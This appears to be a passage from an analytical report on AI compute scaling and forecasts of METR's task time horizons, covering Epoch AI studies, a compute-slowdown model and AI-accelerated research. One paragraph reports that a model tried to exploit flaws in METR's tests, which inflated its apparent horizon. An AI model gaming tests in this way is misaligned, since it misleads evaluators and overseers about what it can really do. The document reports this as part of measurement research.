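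The leaders could avoid slowing down if the whole industry sped up. Epoch AI calculates that this would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with cheaper computing. If compute per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, expenditure would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of what the world now produces. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy.

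Even at a slower rate, leading developers could expand 2.5- to threefold a year if the cloud companies kept raising their spending by 70% a year.

### Whether scaling can last until 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI were more optimistic. They examined power, chip production, training data and the delays in moving data through a very large network of chips. Power and chip production looked like the tightest constraints, but the researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That would be as large an increase in training compute over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2.

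A run of that size would take 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. To reach it by the end of 2030, training compute would have to triple every year from July 2025. Its trend has been to grow four- or fivefold a year, so growth could slow noticeably and the forecast could still be right.

Present data make the hardware look attainable. At 40% utilisation over 8.6 months, the training run would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than sellers had delivered worldwide by the end of 2025. If the record size for a single site grows 2.3-fold a year from Colossus 2's current size, it would reach 22 million in early 2030, or a year earlier at the older rate of 3.3-fold. Such a site would draw roughly 7 GW if computing per watt keeps rising 1.4-fold a year until late 2029.

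Cost is a larger obstacle. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $300 billion, and the developer would have to devote the whole site to one training run for most of a year. Companies have so far preferred to divide their chips between serving users, running experiments and training several models. The 2024 study is therefore better evidence of what the industry could build than of what any one developer will choose to train.

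### How a compute slowdown would affect ability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon . Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by an algorithmic gain *A*:

**Y = F(A × C)**

In the second, which comes from the economics of innovation, developers discover better algorithms by using experiment compute *E*:

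**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The constant λ measures how much additional experiment compute helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. When *E* grows steadily, algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down until E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. From then on, *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months while compute is growing so quickly.

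The horizon's growth therefore depends on compute twice, through training and through the discovery of algorithms. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate *g*:

**Growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g**

Here γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Growth rates in the model are logarithmic, so halving the growth of a quantity that quadruples each year means that it doubles each year instead. Between 2019 and 2025 both compute and the horizon grew at roughly constant rates. If the other terms are constant too, γ must have been constant, and halving compute growth would halve the growth of the horizon.

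Whitfill and colleagues use estimates of γ ≈ 0.454 and λ/β ≈ 0.95, which give a coefficient of about 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should then grow 3.4-fold a year and double every 6.8 months, which is close to METR's long-run figure of seven months.

The historical fit does not prove that compute caused the growth, because staff and investment also rose during those years. An appendix adds human researchers to the second equation, with their number continuing to grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including researchers makes little difference because their number grows slowly compared with compute.

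### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models trained with the same methods should fall on a straight line when their horizons are plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and the line should have the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They mostly inferred the horizons from benchmark scores, but they also had direct measurements for Llama, made less carefully than METR's usually are.

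A regression on 30 data points used one shared slope and gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after removing those levels. The points levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters changed with model size. Replacing each model's compute with the amount that an ideally balanced run would have needed for the same loss raised the explained share to 94.9%.

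This is a reasonable result over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from just two families. Any theory with a constant γ would pass the same test, including one in which algorithms improve for reasons unrelated to compute. A curve in which γ falls as compute rises fits better, at 0.972. If that curve is right, hard tasks take even longer to reach, and a slowdown would delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

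Whether γ stays steady also depends on how hard each doubling of the horizon is. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The Llama and Qwen models probably had horizons of minutes, so their slope may overstate the gains from extra compute on longer tasks.

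### The forecast against newer measurements

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because they require more years of growth after the slowdown begins, whereas easy ones are reached before it.

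OpenAI's later plans do not change this picture much. Epoch AI reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At 12 GW, its power capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025. With more efficient chips, its computing power would grow about 3.5-fold a year, a mild slowdown from fourfold. The sharper slowdown in the forecast comes after the period covered by OpenAI's updated plans.

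The horizon has grown much faster than the model predicts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, based on METR's data as of October 2026. To produce that rate with a coefficient of 0.885, compute would have had to grow about ninefold a year, or sixfold at the slow end of the interval, but OpenAI's grew fourfold. The speed-up began around the time of the first reasoning models, so the explanations for the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index could also apply here.

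METR updated its time-horizon measurements in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take humans about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from then, it would have reached 40 hours only around January 2028.

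Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the formula gives new dates for different rates of compute growth. A month of work counts as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

| Yearly growth in research compute | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold (recent pace) | January 2028 | early 2030 |
| 3-fold (headroom used up) | May 2028 | late 2030 |
| 2.5-fold (slower chip sales) | August 2028 | autumn 2031 |
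| 1.49-fold (budgets frozen) | December 2030 | about 2038 |
| Any rate, if the 3.6-month doubling continues | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |

Even if budgets are frozen, AI can do one-month tasks before 2033, because the starting point is much higher than Whitfill and colleagues expected. Losing headroom delays capabilities by months rather than years. A spending freeze delays them far more, especially for one-year tasks, though no company has announced anything like it.

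The starting point for these projections is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times used to measure time horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 17 hours instead of 40, models reach one-month tasks in early 2029 rather than May 2028, assuming threefold compute growth.

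Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted attempts to exploit flaws in the tests as failures. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It also considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them.

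### AI research on fixed compute

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research enough to make up for scarce compute. In their main equation, only experiment compute improves algorithms, so adding automated researchers would have no effect. They state that their forecast applies only until that assumption fails.

The link between growth in training compute and capability progress may already be weakening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and found that its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95%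 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduces the ratio to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is METR's judgement, not a measurement.

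Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to estimate how much faster algorithms must improve for the overall pace of AI progress to double. If algorithms accounted for a share *s* of earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast as before. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for doubts about the size and cause of the acceleration.

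Cotra assumes that research labour and experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. The requirement rises further as researchers use up the easier ideas faster, and Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. If algorithms supplied 41% of earlier progress, as in the simple split between compute and algorithms, the same calculation also gives about twelvefold before allowing for harder ideas. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the agreement is only mild support.

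Cotra argues that the effect could compound, because better models make researchers faster and help produce even better models. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers shows how much AI labour would be needed to replace growth in compute. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year and human staff 1.6-fold. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, tenfold annual growth in effective research labour more than makes up the loss. If compute stops growing, labour has to grow about 28-fold every year to keep the horizon on its old path. Cotra's tenfold gain would provide less than one year of that growth.

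Whether AI could keep supplying that much labour depends on how much algorithmic progress increases AI's research labour. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies effective research labour by 2^*k* and compute is fixed, the same equation gives ever faster progress only when *k* exceeds 1 ÷ (0.67 × 0.95), or about 1.6, where 0.67 is the weight on labour. With Cotra's equal weights, the threshold is about 2.1. Halving the compute needed to run a model lets a laboratory run twice as many copies, which makes *k* about 1. The rest of the required increase in labour would have to come from each copy becoming a better researcher.

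These calculations all assume that labour can substitute for experiments to some degree. Anthropic's experience supports that assumption, but it does not show what happens when compute is fixed, because the company's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. No leading laboratory has yet had to improve its models with a constant supply of chips. Tadepalli's objection that more productive researchers also receive more compute applies here too.

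Good judgement is the main way researchers can save compute, since someone who picks the right experiment does not have to run ten others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included tests of this kind of skill. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI systems with that weakness can write and run experiments very quickly when they do research, but they would need a growing supply of chips to run them on.
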